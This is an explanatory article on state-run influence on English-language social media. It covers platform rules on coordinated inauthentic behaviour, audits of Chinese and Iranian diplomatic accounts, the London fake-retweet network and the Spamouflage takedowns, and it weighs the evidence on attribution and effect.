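# State-run influence on English-language social media: official accounts, fake amplification and the evidence on their effects

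## State accounts, soft power and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

State-run influence on social media is governments' use of platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) to shape what people in other countries think and talk about. Much of this work is open, with embassies, ambassadors, foreign ministries and state broadcasters posting under their own names. Around 2022, the US State Department ran some 423 accounts on Twitter and the Chinese foreign ministry some 270. Governments and their contractors also run accounts under false names, sometimes to make official posts look popular and sometimes to pose as ordinary citizens. The term *influence operation* covers both official and fake accounts, because it means any organised effort, open or covert, to shape a public's opinions or conversation.

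### Soft power and public diplomacy

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term *soft power* for a state's ability to get what it wants through attraction rather than coercion or payment. In *Soft Power and Higher Education*, he traced it to a country's culture, political ideals and policies at home and abroad. He later described coercion as sticks, payment as carrots and attraction as honey in *The Future of American Soft Power* (Social Europe, 2025).

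*Public diplomacy* is a government's open communication with the public of another country. It is one way of seeking soft power but is distinct from it, although Nye (2008) treated the two together in *Public Diplomacy and Soft Power*. An ambassador who posts photographs of donated medicine is practising public diplomacy. The ambassador's country gains soft power if readers come to like it and their government then finds it easier to cooperate with it. A government can post a great deal without gaining much soft power. In Majalla's *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Nye cited an estimate that China spent $10 billion a year on its soft power instruments, and judged the return minimal.

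In the same essay, Nye distinguished soft power from *sharp power*, which works through deception. Nye argued that all persuasion involves some choice of framing and becomes coercive only when the framing deceives people and so limits their choice. In Asia Times (2018), Nye gave two Chinese examples. When Xinhua, the state news agency, broadcasts openly abroad, audiences know the source and can discount what they hear, but listeners can't do this when China Radio International covertly backs 33 radio stations in 14 countries. Nye conceded that the line is not always easy to see. One reason is surely that disclosure comes in degrees, since a viewer who has never heard of a broadcaster learns nothing from its logo.

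Governments often try to influence people in English even where few speak it as a first language. One English post can serve readers in dozens of countries. Most Twitter users in India use English, and Chinese diplomats typically write in English when addressing them. English posts also reach the international press. Harsh attacks on the United States and its allies make up only about 5 per cent of Chinese diplomats' Twitter posts, but major outlets around the world report them to people who have never opened the accounts. The language of a post is therefore weak evidence of its intended audience, and the number of English posts is a poor measure of how much effort a state directs at Americans or Britons.

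### Kinds of account

A *state-affiliated account* is one run by a government, an official or a state-controlled news outlet, whether or not the platform labels it. For news outlets, the difficulty is deciding what counts as control. TikTok's test, set out in *State-Affiliated Media Advertisers* (2025), is whether a government controls an outlet's editorial output or decisions, and the company relies on outside experts for the evidence. A publicly funded broadcaster that chooses its own stories would not meet that test.

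A *bot* is an account that posts wholly or mostly by automation. A *fake persona* is an account presented as belonging to someone who does not exist, and either a person or a program may run it. People often call both "bots". An account that automatically announces when the space station will pass over New York is a bot but involves no deception. A clerk who types posts as an invented retired nurse from Ohio is running a fake persona without automation.

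*Amplification* is reposting, liking or replying that makes a post more visible or look more popular. Ordinary users amplify posts all the time, and their activity is *organic* even when thousands of them do the same thing at once, as after a football match. *Attribution* is the claim that a given state or organisation runs a network of accounts, together with the evidence for that claim.

### What the platforms forbid

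The covert side of this work is usually called *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, a term that comes from Facebook. In an October 2018 press call, Facebook (2018) defined it as creating networks of accounts to mislead others about who the account holders are or what they are doing. That December, Gleicher (2018), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, released a video on what the term meant and how it differed from "fake news".

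Gleicher (2019) wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what manipulation campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from real supporters. Facebook therefore acted against campaigns for deceptive behaviour, such as concealing who was behind them, making themselves look more popular or trustworthy than they were, or evading enforcement. Under the 2019 policy, it kept its broadest penalties for "foreign or government interference", meaning coordinated inauthentic behaviour by foreigners who targeted another country's debate or by a government that targeted its own citizens. Spam and fake engagement that did not depend mainly on fake accounts counted only as "inauthentic behaviour", and the penalty might be no more than a warning or a lower place in people's feeds.

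Facebook counted a campaign as coordinated inauthentic behaviour only if fake accounts were "central" to it, which left much to its investigators' judgement. *Hoodwinked* (2020), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, described the policy as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery".

Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour has since changed more than once. The *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) added a requirement that the accounts be part of an effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. The company, now named Meta, later dropped that requirement. Its current rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or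 appear authentic. "Foreign interference" is the same conduct by operators who are not in the same country as their audience. According to the rule's change log, Meta also removed an explicit ban on deceiving users about the popularity of content, and the separate category of government interference. A count of networks removed from 2019 to today therefore mixes several definitions.

According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, the company combined its policies on spam, impersonation, scams and other inauthentic activity without changing their language. The resulting policy, *Authenticity* (2025), requires accounts to be genuine and transparent about their source, identity and popularity, and has no category for governments or foreigners. It forbids unauthorised automation, deceptive fake personas, using several accounts to push the same post or hashtag, and buying or exchanging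 likes, reposts and follows. It permits automated accounts that comply with X's developer policy, up to ten accounts per user for different purposes, and authentic coordination in support of a cause.

TikTok uses the term *covert influence operation*. Its *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) prohibited trying to sway opinion while misleading people about an account's identity, origin, location, popularity or purpose, which a single account could do. The current definition requires a network. Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, wrote that TikTok's investigators look for accounts that coordinate with each other, mislead users or TikTok's systems, and try to manipulate public debate. The guidelines annexed to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) have much the same definition, but also ban posting for a foreign government or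 military "without saying so". TikTok reissued its guidelines in September 2026, and the changes that ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of platforms' terms, recorded concern regulated goods.

All three sets of rules treat an influence campaign as an offence when it deceives people about the speaker or the audience. A fake persona breaks them even if what it posts is true. An ambassador who posts a false statement from their own account generally doesn't, though the post may break separate rules, such as TikTok's on harmful misinformation or X's on manipulated video. Foreign involvement matters less than the term "foreign interference" suggests, because Meta applies the term only to operators who are already deceiving people, and TikTok objects to a foreign sponsor whom the poster has not disclosed. The one exception is a Meta rule that applies even to accounts that hide nothing. It forbids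 governments that have imposed sustained blocks on social media from using official departments and embassies to deny the use of force in an unlawful attack on another state's territory.

A takedown, then, is a finding about conduct. Nobody should read it as a finding that the posts were false.

### Four cases

Four examples show how openness, covertness, coordination and automation combine.

| Case | Open? | Covert? | Coordinated? | Automated? |
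|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled embassy account posts about a trade deal | Yes | No | Not by itself | Usually not |
| Fake accounts repost the embassy's post | The post is | The reposting is | Yes, if one operator runs them | Perhaps |
| A foreign operator posts as an "American voter" | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| A travel vlogger films a trip that a government paid for | The vlogger is | The payment is, if undisclosed | With the sponsor, perhaps | No |

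The embassy post is ordinary public diplomacy. A foreign ministry can coordinate such posts without deceiving anyone, for example by asking forty embassies to publish the same message on the same morning. However, X forbids one operator to post substantially identical content from several accounts unless each version is in a different language, so a ministry that itself ran all forty accounts and posted the same English text from each would seem to breach the rule as written.

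When fake accounts repost the embassy's message, they add covert amplification to open speech. Oxford researchers looked for this combination when they audited the accounts of Chinese diplomats. X and TikTok explicitly ban such boosting. Meta no longer lists false popularity as an offence in this policy, but it still bans using fake accounts to deceive users about the identity or origin of an audience, so it probably prohibits these reposts too. The embassy isn't necessarily responsible, because a contractor padding its results, an admirer, or even an opponent hoping to embarrass the ambassador could have bought the reposts.

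The "American voter" persona is entirely covert, yet one employee can run it by hand from a single account. Everything in its posts may be accurate, including the price of petrol. X and TikTok both forbid personas invented to mislead, even when only one account is involved. Meta describes inauthentic behaviour as the work of a network, so a single fake voter does not fit that description well, although Meta's specific ban on using fake accounts to deceive people about identity seems to apply.

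A vlogger whose trip a government paid for is the hardest case to classify, because the person and the trip are both real. If the vlogger discloses the sponsor, the video is open promotion, and TikTok lets eligible government bodies advertise tourism and culture after a certification process. If the vlogger doesn't, viewers are misled about the sponsor, though every account involved is genuine. TikTok prohibits this, at least when the vlogger is posting on the government's behalf. Whether accepting a free flight with no script counts as doing so is debatable, and the ban falls under a definition that refers to networks. TikTok's commercial rules may still apply, since creators must disclose any incentive for promoting a product or service. Payment to promote a political cause would break TikTok's ban on paid political advertising, even if disclosed. Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic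 behaviour doesn't cover the vlogger, who has no false identity, and X's authenticity policy has no specific clause on hidden sponsors. Viewers also couldn't distinguish the sponsored video from one of the same street by an unpaid vlogger who admires the country just by watching them.

These differences limit every method of detection. Software that looks for automation will miss the fake voter whose posts are typed by hand. A search for accounts that act in unison will flag sincere campaigners along with the fakes, and both methods will miss the vlogger.

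### From fake accounts to changed minds

Public descriptions of influence operations tend to combine five claims that each need their own evidence: that the accounts are fake, that they are coordinated, that a state runs them, that people see the posts, and that the posts change people's minds.

Stolen photographs and copied biographies are good evidence that an account is fake, but not that it works with others, since fraudsters and lone harassers also use fake accounts. To establish coordination, investigators look for further evidence, such as shared devices or a common operator, and even then the motive may be money. Pegum noted that profit-seekers commonly exploit elections to attract engagement, and that spam and fake engagement are far more common than influence operations. TikTok blocked more than 36 billion fake likes in the first half of 2024 and, over most of that year, removed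 about 70,000 accounts for covert influence. These figures count different things and can't be compared directly, but an outsider who finds fake accounts posting about an election should consider spam before suspecting a foreign government.

Linking a coordinated network to a state is harder still. When it removed 32 Pages and accounts in July 2018, Facebook (2018) declined to say which group or country was responsible. That October it linked another 82 Pages, groups and accounts to Iran, but it had found no ties to the Iranian government and could not say for sure who was behind them. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) explains why such gaps persist. DiResta analysed takedowns for years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that worked on data from the platforms. A platform can see internet addresses, login patterns and device information,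 which may establish that a network operates from China but do not always establish who runs it or whether the Chinese government directs it.

A state may also run a large network that hardly anyone notices. DiResta, whose rule was that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*", described six networks aimed at the 2022 US midterm elections. Twitter had connected three to China and three to Iran. Together they produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, about 84 per cent, received no likes. Likes are an imperfect measure of attention, because people read many posts without reacting, and one of the tweets drew 31,303 engagements. Still, the figures suggest that the networks did not attract wide attention.

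*Exposure*, meaning that a post appeared in someone's feed, does not establish that the post persuaded them either. The person may scroll past, disbelieve the post, or already hold the same opinion. To show that a post changed minds, researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, and random assignment is the surest way to make the groups similar.

Researchers can establish in any order whether an account is fake, who runs it, whether people see its posts and whether the posts persuade them. With a labelled embassy post, the first two answers are already known, and the open questions are whether anyone sees it and whether it persuades them. An experiment can show that a message persuades people who were asked to read it, without showing whether anyone would have come across it on a platform. News reports more often describe fake accounts without evidence that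 people saw their posts or were persuaded by them. According to DiResta, X announced in August 2026 that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. The larger figure gives the size of the farm and doesn't show whether any Americans read its posts.

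## Audits of diplomats and state media on English-language platforms

Researchers don't have to prove who runs an embassy's account. They can list a government's official accounts, collect everything those accounts post over several months, and then look at the users who spread it. These studies, often called audits, give fairly reliable counts of what a state publishes openly. Most of the disagreement is about why other people repost it, for which audits provide much weaker evidence.

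### The Oxford and AP audit of Chinese accounts

The best-known audit, *China's Public Diplomacy Operations* (2021) by Schliebs, Bailey and colleagues, describes a seven-month investigation by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Associated Press (AP). The researchers merged three lists of Chinese diplomatic accounts. One came from the Hamilton Dashboard, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's tracker of state accounts, and the AP compiled another. The Oxford team built the third by searching Twitter for phrases such as "Chinese Ambassador" with the name of each United Nations member, and by checking whom the best-known diplomats followed. The merged list contained 189 diplomatic accounts on Twitter and 84 on Facebook. The researchers added 176 accounts belonging to ten large state media outlets, including Xinhua, the broadcaster CGTN and the newspaper Global Times.

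The often-repeated figure of "270 diplomats" seems to come from adding together the account totals for the two platforms. Many of the accounts belong to embassies, and some embassies appear twice, so it is a count of accounts, not people.

From 9 June 2020 to 23 February 2021, the team tried to record every post through the platforms' data feeds. Power cuts at Oxford interrupted the work on three days, but the researchers estimated that they captured about 99 per cent of what Twitter's feed supplied. The diplomats tweeted 201,382 times, or 778 times a day. More than half of these tweets (111,023) were retweets, and 63,017 were original. The diplomats also posted 34,041 times on Facebook.

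The researchers found that 150,823 users retweeted the diplomats 735,664 times between 9 June and 31 January. The most active 1 per cent, about 1,500 accounts, made nearly half of those retweets, and 151 accounts made a quarter. Among users who retweeted diplomats more than a hundred times, 11 per cent typically left less than ten seconds between retweets.

On 1 March 2021, the team checked whether each retweeter's account still existed. Twitter had suspended 8,452 of the accounts that retweeted the diplomats, and these had made 74,648 retweets, just over one in ten of all the retweets the diplomats received. Including accounts that retweeted state media raised the total to 26,879 suspended accounts and 198,700 retweets. This was a smaller share of all retweets, about 7 per cent, because state media received far more retweets than the diplomats.

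The team also found that only 27 of the 189 diplomatic accounts (14 per cent) carried Twitter's government label, compared with about 90 per cent of the state media accounts. Some accounts were left unlabelled on purpose, since Twitter said it meant to label only senior officials and institutions that speak for a country abroad. Still, 36 of the 80 embassy accounts had Twitter's verification badge but no government label, which seems inconsistent with that policy.

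Chinese state media posts on Twitter and Facebook drew 355 million likes, about 309 million of them on English-language Facebook pages. Chinese diplomats' tweets drew about 4.5 million. The researchers tested the authenticity of engagement only on Twitter, because Twitter supplied usernames and times for each retweet. The audit therefore doesn't show how much of the engagement on Facebook was genuine.

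The averages also hide large differences between embassies. Suspended accounts supplied more than 60 per cent of retweets for the embassies in Angola and Greece. This finding was widely repeated, but those embassies received only 143 and 176 retweets in the whole period, so each percentage represents perhaps a hundred retweets from suspended accounts. The ambassador to Saudi Arabia received more than 38,000 retweets, 4 per cent of them from suspended accounts.

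Chinese diplomatic accounts that relied on a few users for most of their retweets did not always get many retweets from suspended accounts. Five users made 68 per cent of the retweets of the embassy in Nigeria, but accounts that Twitter had suspended made only 4 per cent. The ambassador to Poland had the most concentrated retweets of any diplomat in the study, and 2 per cent came from suspended accounts. These figures could mean that Twitter missed a good deal of manipulation, or that a few enthusiasts can dominate the retweets of a small account. Some of the most prolific amplifiers may also have been other Chinese diplomats, whom the AP's network analysis identified as the most active amplifiers within the state's own network.

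### The London network

Liu Xiaoming, China's ambassador to Britain until early 2021, received more retweets from suspended accounts than any other Chinese ambassador. In a companion study, *China's Inauthentic UK Twitter Diplomacy* (2021), the same four researchers collected every retweet of and reply to the accounts of Liu and the London embassy from June 2020 to January 2021. The two accounts tweeted 3,070 times and received 45,332 retweets and 52,733 replies.

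The researchers identified 62 accounts within that activity that appeared to be working together. None had a real name or a genuine profile picture. Many posed as residents of Britain, with handles such as @JenniferatUK, and one had the biography "political affairs commentator from London". Nearly all amplified only the Chinese diplomats in London, whereas other very active accounts typically amplified dozens of Chinese officials.

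Several kinds of evidence pointed to coordination:

- **Creation.** Someone had set up 18 of the accounts in batches on five days in April and August 2020. Four appeared within seven minutes on the morning of 23 April, three of them with handles beginning "Caterpi", "ladybug" and "Bumbleb".
- **Waking and sleeping.** Sixteen accounts that had been silent began amplifying the diplomats on 12 and 13 August. Nine of these dated from between 2016 and 2019, so the operators had probably kept them in reserve or bought them. The AP found that the accounts which woke in August went quiet after Liu left his post.
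- **Timing.** Some pairs of accounts retweeted or replied to the same diplomat within sixty seconds of each other more than eighty times. This often happened hours or days after the original tweet, so the tweet's appearance could not have prompted both accounts.
- **Shift work.** On many days one account retweeted the ambassador dozens of times within seconds, then fell silent as the next account took over. The order was the same each time, with up to five accounts in the chain, and the researchers inferred that one person was logging in and out.
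- **Wording.** More than half of the accounts had at least once posted a reply or quote-tweet identical to another account's. On average, they shared 49 four-to-six-word phrases with the ambassador or the embassy.

The researchers compared the network with the other 6,414 users who had engaged with the London diplomats and retweeted a Chinese diplomat. These users shared on average half a phrase with the embassy or ambassador, and none of them posted identical replies. The contrast is partly a result of how the researchers chose the groups. They admitted an account to the network only if it showed distinctive signs of coordination or probably shared an operator with another member, and everyone else became the comparison group. An outside group, such as people who retweeted the French ambassador, would have been a better comparison. Shared phrases are also weak evidence when they include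 official slogans such as "shared future for mankind", which any admirer of the Chinese government might repeat. The batches, the fixed order of log-ins and the identical replies are much harder to explain innocently, especially when they occur in the same small set of accounts.

The 62 accounts, 1 per cent of the users who amplified the London diplomats, retweeted Ambassador Liu 18,784 times. This was 44 per cent of the retweets he received, and their share reached 75 per cent in some weeks. They also made 30 per cent of the retweets of the embassy and 20 per cent of the replies to the ambassador. By the study's figures, the network raised Liu's retweet count by about four-fifths; Marcel Schliebs, the lead researcher, told Coda Story that it "nearly doubled" the count.

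Twitter had already suspended 31 of the accounts by 1 March 2021, and two more had disappeared. The other 29 stayed active until the researchers reported them on 28 April. The global audit found that 25 per cent of Liu's retweets came from suspended accounts, while the AP later put the share at more than half. The delay in suspensions probably explains most of this difference, because a check on a single date counts only the manipulation that the platform has caught by then.

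Few of the 62 accounts had any genuine followers, and other users hardly responded to their replies. Schliebs and colleagues suggested two ways the network might still have mattered, but measured neither. The extra retweets could have led Twitter's software to show Liu's posts to more people, or they could have raised his or the embassy's standing by making them appear to have broad support among the target audience.

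### Who was behind the retweets

Neither Oxford paper attributes the accounts to the Chinese government. Schliebs and colleagues wrote that open data could not establish which state or non-state actor was responsible for the London network, or whether it had one operator or several. Bailey said in a later interview (China Media Project, *Tracking China’s Social Media Influence Operations*, 2021) that the team believed Twitter and Facebook had more data to work out who was behind such operations.

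Accounts that had not been suspended made nearly nine in ten of the retweets of the diplomats' posts, but the AP wrote, in an article carried by the local news site Chapelboro, that "an army of fake accounts" had powered China's rise on Twitter. In the same article, the AP acknowledged that the investigators could not determine whether the Chinese government sponsored the fake accounts, and that heavy retweeting by a few users was "not necessarily inauthentic".

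A suspension shows that Twitter judged an account to have broken a rule, but only the company knew which one. Twitter suspended accounts for hate speech and copyright infringement as well as manipulation. It told the AP that it had sanctioned many of the accounts for manipulation, but gave no breakdown. It was also investigating whether a state was involved. A year earlier, in May 2020, the US State Department's Global Engagement Center had made a similar claim, that accounts with probable links to the Chinese Communist Party were boosting Chinese diplomats. Twitter replied that its first look at the department's data did not support this.

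China's foreign ministry denied using any trickery on social media and told the AP that there was "no so-called misleading propaganda". The London embassy asked why, if retweeting its posts was against the rules, those rules should not apply even more to retweets of "malicious rumors" about China. This misses the point of the London study, since the rules allow people to retweet an embassy but not to do so through several fake accounts posing as Londoners.

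Amplification does not require an order from Beijing, and some amplifiers may be sincere nationalists. Zhao Lijian, then a foreign ministry spokesman known for combative posts, had followers who used his photograph and usernames resembling his, and the Oxford team accepted that they might be real fans. Patriotic volunteers can also organise themselves. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) describes accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party that openly declared their allegiance and encouraged one another's followers to follow the whole group. Sincere supporters can coordinate, but it is harder to believe that one would switch among five false identities in the same order day after day.

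A commercial contractor fits the London evidence better. The researchers Mareike Ohlberg and Jessica Batke read thousands of Chinese government procurement notices and found agencies buying networks of accounts to "guide public opinion". Most of the contracts concerned Chinese platforms, but Ohlberg told the AP that a growing number since 2017 had also covered Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. A contractor paid by the retweet would have reason to reuse a few dozen cheap accounts, whether or not Londoners found them convincing. The notices show that such services were for sale, but not that the embassy, or anyone acting for it, bought one.

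Ordinary spam could explain part of the worldwide total, since spammers often repost popular accounts to make their own look active. Suspended accounts made 20 per cent of the retweets of Xinhua's English-language sports account, compared with 8 per cent for the combative Global Times. If political direction were the main cause, the Global Times would probably have the higher share. Spam is a poor explanation for the London accounts, which did almost nothing except promote two Chinese officials.

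The worldwide figure also lacks a baseline. Schliebs and colleagues did not run the same check on American, Indian or French diplomats, so nobody knows what share of their retweets came from accounts that Twitter later suspended. A figure of 10 per cent would be striking if the norm for political accounts were 2 per cent, but not if it were 8 per cent. The London finding is therefore much stronger. It makes deliberate, deceptive coordination very likely, and makes it plausible, though unproven, that a Chinese state client commissioned it.

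### What official accounts post

Much of what governments post abroad is mild, such as posts about national holidays, scholarships, trade figures and scenery. Harsh attacks make up only about 5 per cent of Chinese diplomats' tweets. Liu defended the harsher style in February 2021, tweeting that there were "wolf warriors", the nickname for China's more aggressive diplomats, because there were wolves in the world to fight.

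In a dispute, Chinese diplomats can openly help distribute material from state media and the foreign ministry. In early February 2021, Xinhua published a "fact check" of 24 alleged lies about Xinjiang, where China is accused of genocide against the Uyghur minority. Other state media picked it up, the foreign ministry promoted it at a press conference, and Chinese diplomats in at least sixteen countries tweeted it. Zhao Alexandre Huang, who studies Chinese diplomatic communication, found a similar pattern in the trade dispute with the United States, when diplomats repackaged material that the foreign ministry had first published on Weibo, a Chinese platform. He called the ministry's Weibo account "a central kitchen of information".

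American embassies adapt their posts to the country they are in. Shahin and Huang (2019), in *Friend, Ally, or Rival?*, collected all tweets posted from June to September 2018 by thirteen official US accounts (six in Britain, six in India and one in China). They found that the missions used Twitter in very different ways, and argued that the differences reflected a US view of Britain as a friend, India as an ally and China as a rival. The paper opens with an example from Beijing, where a US mission installed an air-quality monitor in 2008 and published its hourly readings on Twitter. The United States did nothing similar in London, although Britain's industrial pollution per head was almost as high as China's.

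The Beijing monitor illustrates a problem with classifying official posts by tone. Its hourly numbers may have embarrassed the Chinese government more than an insult would, though they were neither rude nor false. A count of harsh language would put them with the friendly or neutral posts. The 5 per cent figure for China has the same weakness because it measures how often diplomats are aggressive, not how much of their output serves a quarrel with a rival.

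### Iranian embassies in the 2026 war

The largest recent audits concern Iran. After the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026, Iranian embassies began posting jokes, memes and AI-generated videos, most of them mocking President Trump. When Trump demanded in a post full of expletives that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The embassy in South Africa added that the key was under the flowerpot. AFP's *With Legos, trolling and Twain, Iran pushes war narrative on social media* (2026) pointed out that X is blocked inside Iran, so the audience was abroad.

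*Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026) compares the activity of about 150 diplomatic and government accounts in the 50 days before the war and the first 50 days of it. It was published by ISD, the think tank that had criticised Facebook's rules. Posts rose from roughly 10,500 to 40,000, views from 55 million to 896 million, and likes from about 660,000 to 22 million. Some of that growth came from posting more, but views per post still rose about fourfold and likes per post about ninefold. The embassy in South Africa went from some 4,000 followers to more than 150,000.

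The share totals are less trustworthy. Sikora and Bodnar counted 76 million shares in the war period, more than three times the number of likes, although the most-liked post had 216,000 likes and the most-shared only 46,000 shares. This may be because their software credited every repost with all the shares of the original, so the shares of a popular post by the foreign minister would be counted again each time an embassy reposted it.

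ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) covers a longer period and a narrower group. ASL19, an organisation that works on internet freedom in Iran, followed 98 embassies and consulates from 28 February to 10 May. They posted more than 42,600 times, 44 per cent of it reposts, and received 597 million views. English accounted for 55.6 per cent of the posts, with Spanish a distant second at 9.9 per cent. ASL19 sorted the messages into five themes:

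- mockery of the United States
- hostility to Israel
- military strength and control of the Strait of Hormuz
- civilian deaths and martyrdom
- pride in Iran as an ancient civilisation

A smaller share of the posts were friendly, including some about ties with Japan. Even friendly posts could be useful in the war. The embassy in Thailand declared its love of Italian food and football just as Trump was quarrelling with Italy's prime minister.

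Much of the successful material was not Iranian. *'Slopaganda'*, a report by EBU Spotlight, a fact-checking network of European public broadcasters, traced many of the videos to outside creators. A German comedian made a song parody that brought the embassy in South Africa 8.8 million views, and responded with a new video in which a fake Trump complained that the embassy was not supposed to publish the parody. Other suppliers were closer to the state. One of the makers of a popular series of Lego-style videos told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", after earlier describing the team as fully independent.

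Sikora and Bodnar concluded that the war alone could not explain the rise in engagement and that the posts had helped online audiences forget or ignore Iran's human rights record. Their data do not establish either claim. Interest in Iran must have soared on 28 February, and without a comparison group, such as other accounts posting about the war, they could not separate the effect of the jokes from that of the war. They also did not measure opinions of Iran. In *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt made the more modest claim that the posts were part of a strategy to undercut American soft power. The content of the posts supports this claim about Iran's aims well enough.

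Neither audit examined who supplied the likes and reposts. A network the size of the London one, which produced fewer than 30,000 retweets and replies in eight months, would make no visible difference to 22 million likes, but larger networks were active. ISD's *Iran takes new approach to war propaganda* (2026) reports that two pro-Iranian networks on X received more than a billion views in the war's first month. The ADL, an American group that monitors antisemitism, reported that several Iranian embassies had shared material from these networks. If so, the embassies were amplifying the networks, the reverse of what happened in London, and an audit that looks only at who reposts the ambassador would miss this. ASL19 also found it unclear who directed the embassies' posting and whether everyone running the accounts was Iranian.

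### The missing comparisons

Coverage of other governments is thin. One of the fuller accounts of American posts about the same war is *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) by Global Times, an interested party and one of the Chinese state outlets in the Oxford audit. It criticised the White House for AI-generated videos that mixed footage of airstrikes with popular video effects, but it gives examples rather than a systematic count. ASL19 cited studies that describe unusually synchronised posting by Russian embassies in Europe, Africa and the Indo-Pacific, but synchrony among labelled embassy accounts doesn't show whether the accounts engaging with them are real. There appears to be no comparable published audit of Israeli or Indian official accounts.

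Other studies have collected data on a wider scale. *Networks of Power* (2019) uses 878,241 tweets by leaders and foreign ministers, from a search covering all 193 members of the United Nations, to study how leaders interact with one another. *Invisible Women in Digital Diplomacy* (2023) studies bias against women, using the accounts of ambassadors from 164 countries and several million tweets addressed to them. That dataset is close to what a worldwide version of the London study would need, at least for replies, but the 2023 paper did not look for fake accounts.

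| Audit | Official accounts | Period | Did it check who amplified them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Schliebs and colleagues | 273 diplomatic, 176 state media | June 2020 to February 2021 | Yes, on Twitter only |
| United States, Shahin and Huang | 13 in three countries | June to September 2018 | No |
| Iran, Sikora and Bodnar | About 150 | January to April 2026 | No |
| Iran, ASL19 | 98 embassies and consulates | December 2025 to May 2026 | No |

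The account totals can't be used to rank states by effort because they cover different platforms and types of account. The State Department's own incomplete list had more than 800 accounts across all platforms in 2017, far more than the Oxford team found for China's diplomats, but it included accounts on sites such as Flickr and Pinterest. Sikora and Bodnar's figure for Iran includes politicians, unlike ASL19's.

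Nobody seems to have repeated the whole Oxford design, from the list of accounts to the later check on every retweeter, for another country. This has also become harder because Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool the Oxford team used for Facebook, in 2024. The evidence supports the claim that a deceptive network boosted China's ambassador in London, but not that China's diplomats rely on fake amplification more than other countries' diplomats do. Testing the second claim would require applying the same check to several governments at once.

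## Networks removed by platforms

The Oxford researchers could describe the London accounts in detail, but they couldn't say who ran them. Twitter had better evidence, because platforms keep records the public never sees. Companies usually rely on those records when they remove a network and say who they think was behind it. Takedowns are therefore among the best evidence of who runs fake accounts, though outsiders can rarely check that evidence in full.

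### How investigators trace a network

If one account poses as a nurse in Ohio and another as a student in Texas, they look to the public like two strangers with similar opinions. The platform may see that both log in from the same phone, minutes apart, every weekday, which is strong evidence that one operator runs both. It also sees the phone's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, which may indicate the country where the phone is being used.

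Location is weaker evidence than a shared device, because an operator can route traffic through another country with a virtual private network (VPN). People in mainland China need a VPN or a similar tool to reach X, so even ordinary users there often appear to be elsewhere. But in 2019, Twitter said that part of a network attacking the Hong Kong protests had connected from mainland addresses that China's censors had left unblocked, which suggests official permission.

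DiResta points out that a platform sees what happens on its own service, while outside researchers can follow an operation across several. They can compare wording, look up advertisers, or find the same tracking code on two supposedly unrelated websites. When the Stanford Internet Observatory added such evidence to a platform's, the new evidence supported the company's account of a network in some cases but not others.

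Even a platform's records often don't identify the operator's employer. That takes further evidence, such as a payment or a careless link to a company's own account. Showing that a government gave the orders may take a contract or a leaked document. Platforms indicate how much they have established by describing a network as having a "presumptive country of origin" or links to "individuals associated with" an agency, distinctions that a headline about "Chinese bots" omits.

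### Spamouflage

Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, has monitored one China-linked operation since 2019. It calls the operation Spamouflage because the early accounts hid political posts among spam. Other companies call it Dragonbridge, Taizi Flood or Empire Dragon. By 2024 its fake accounts were active on more than 40 platforms, where they posted and amplified videos and cartoons favourable to China and hostile to its critics.

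*X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) gives the figures from two large disclosures Twitter made in the operation's early years. The article comes from the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, but the figures are Twitter's own. In August 2019, the company identified 936 accounts in what it called a state-backed operation against the Hong Kong protests. It had also suspended about 200,000 related accounts before they became very active. In June 2020, it announced that it had removed a core of 23,750 accounts and about 150,000 more that amplified them. Outside researchers, not Twitter, identified both networks as Spamouflage, and the view that Spamouflage is a single operation spanning seven years rests largely on such judgements.

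Twitter published the posts from the core accounts of the network it removed in 2020. Dube (2021), in *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations*, analysed these roughly 348,000 tweets, about fifteen per account. Most of the accounts were created between October 2019 and March 2020. The tweets were in a mixture of Chinese and English, and were mainly about Hong Kong, the pandemic and Chinese dissidents such as the exiled businessman Guo Wengui. Dube thought their main audience was people in Hong Kong and Chinese people abroad. Posting rose and fell with the working day in China, dipped at lunchtime and dropped at weekends.

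Dube inferred that people had done at least part of the work by hand, as a job. That seems right, although software can imitate office hours. The timing of the tweets can't identify the employer, because a ministry and a marketing firm work similar hours, and Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore are in the same time zone as Beijing. Dube's other main conclusion, that the network existed to amplify material from elsewhere, has weaker support. Dube based it partly on the network's retweets, which made up 52 per cent of its tweets, but more than half of the tweets from China's openly run diplomatic accounts were retweets too. Only three of the 25 accounts that the network mentioned most belonged to it, which is better evidence of amplification, though most ordinary groups of users also mention outsiders more than each other.

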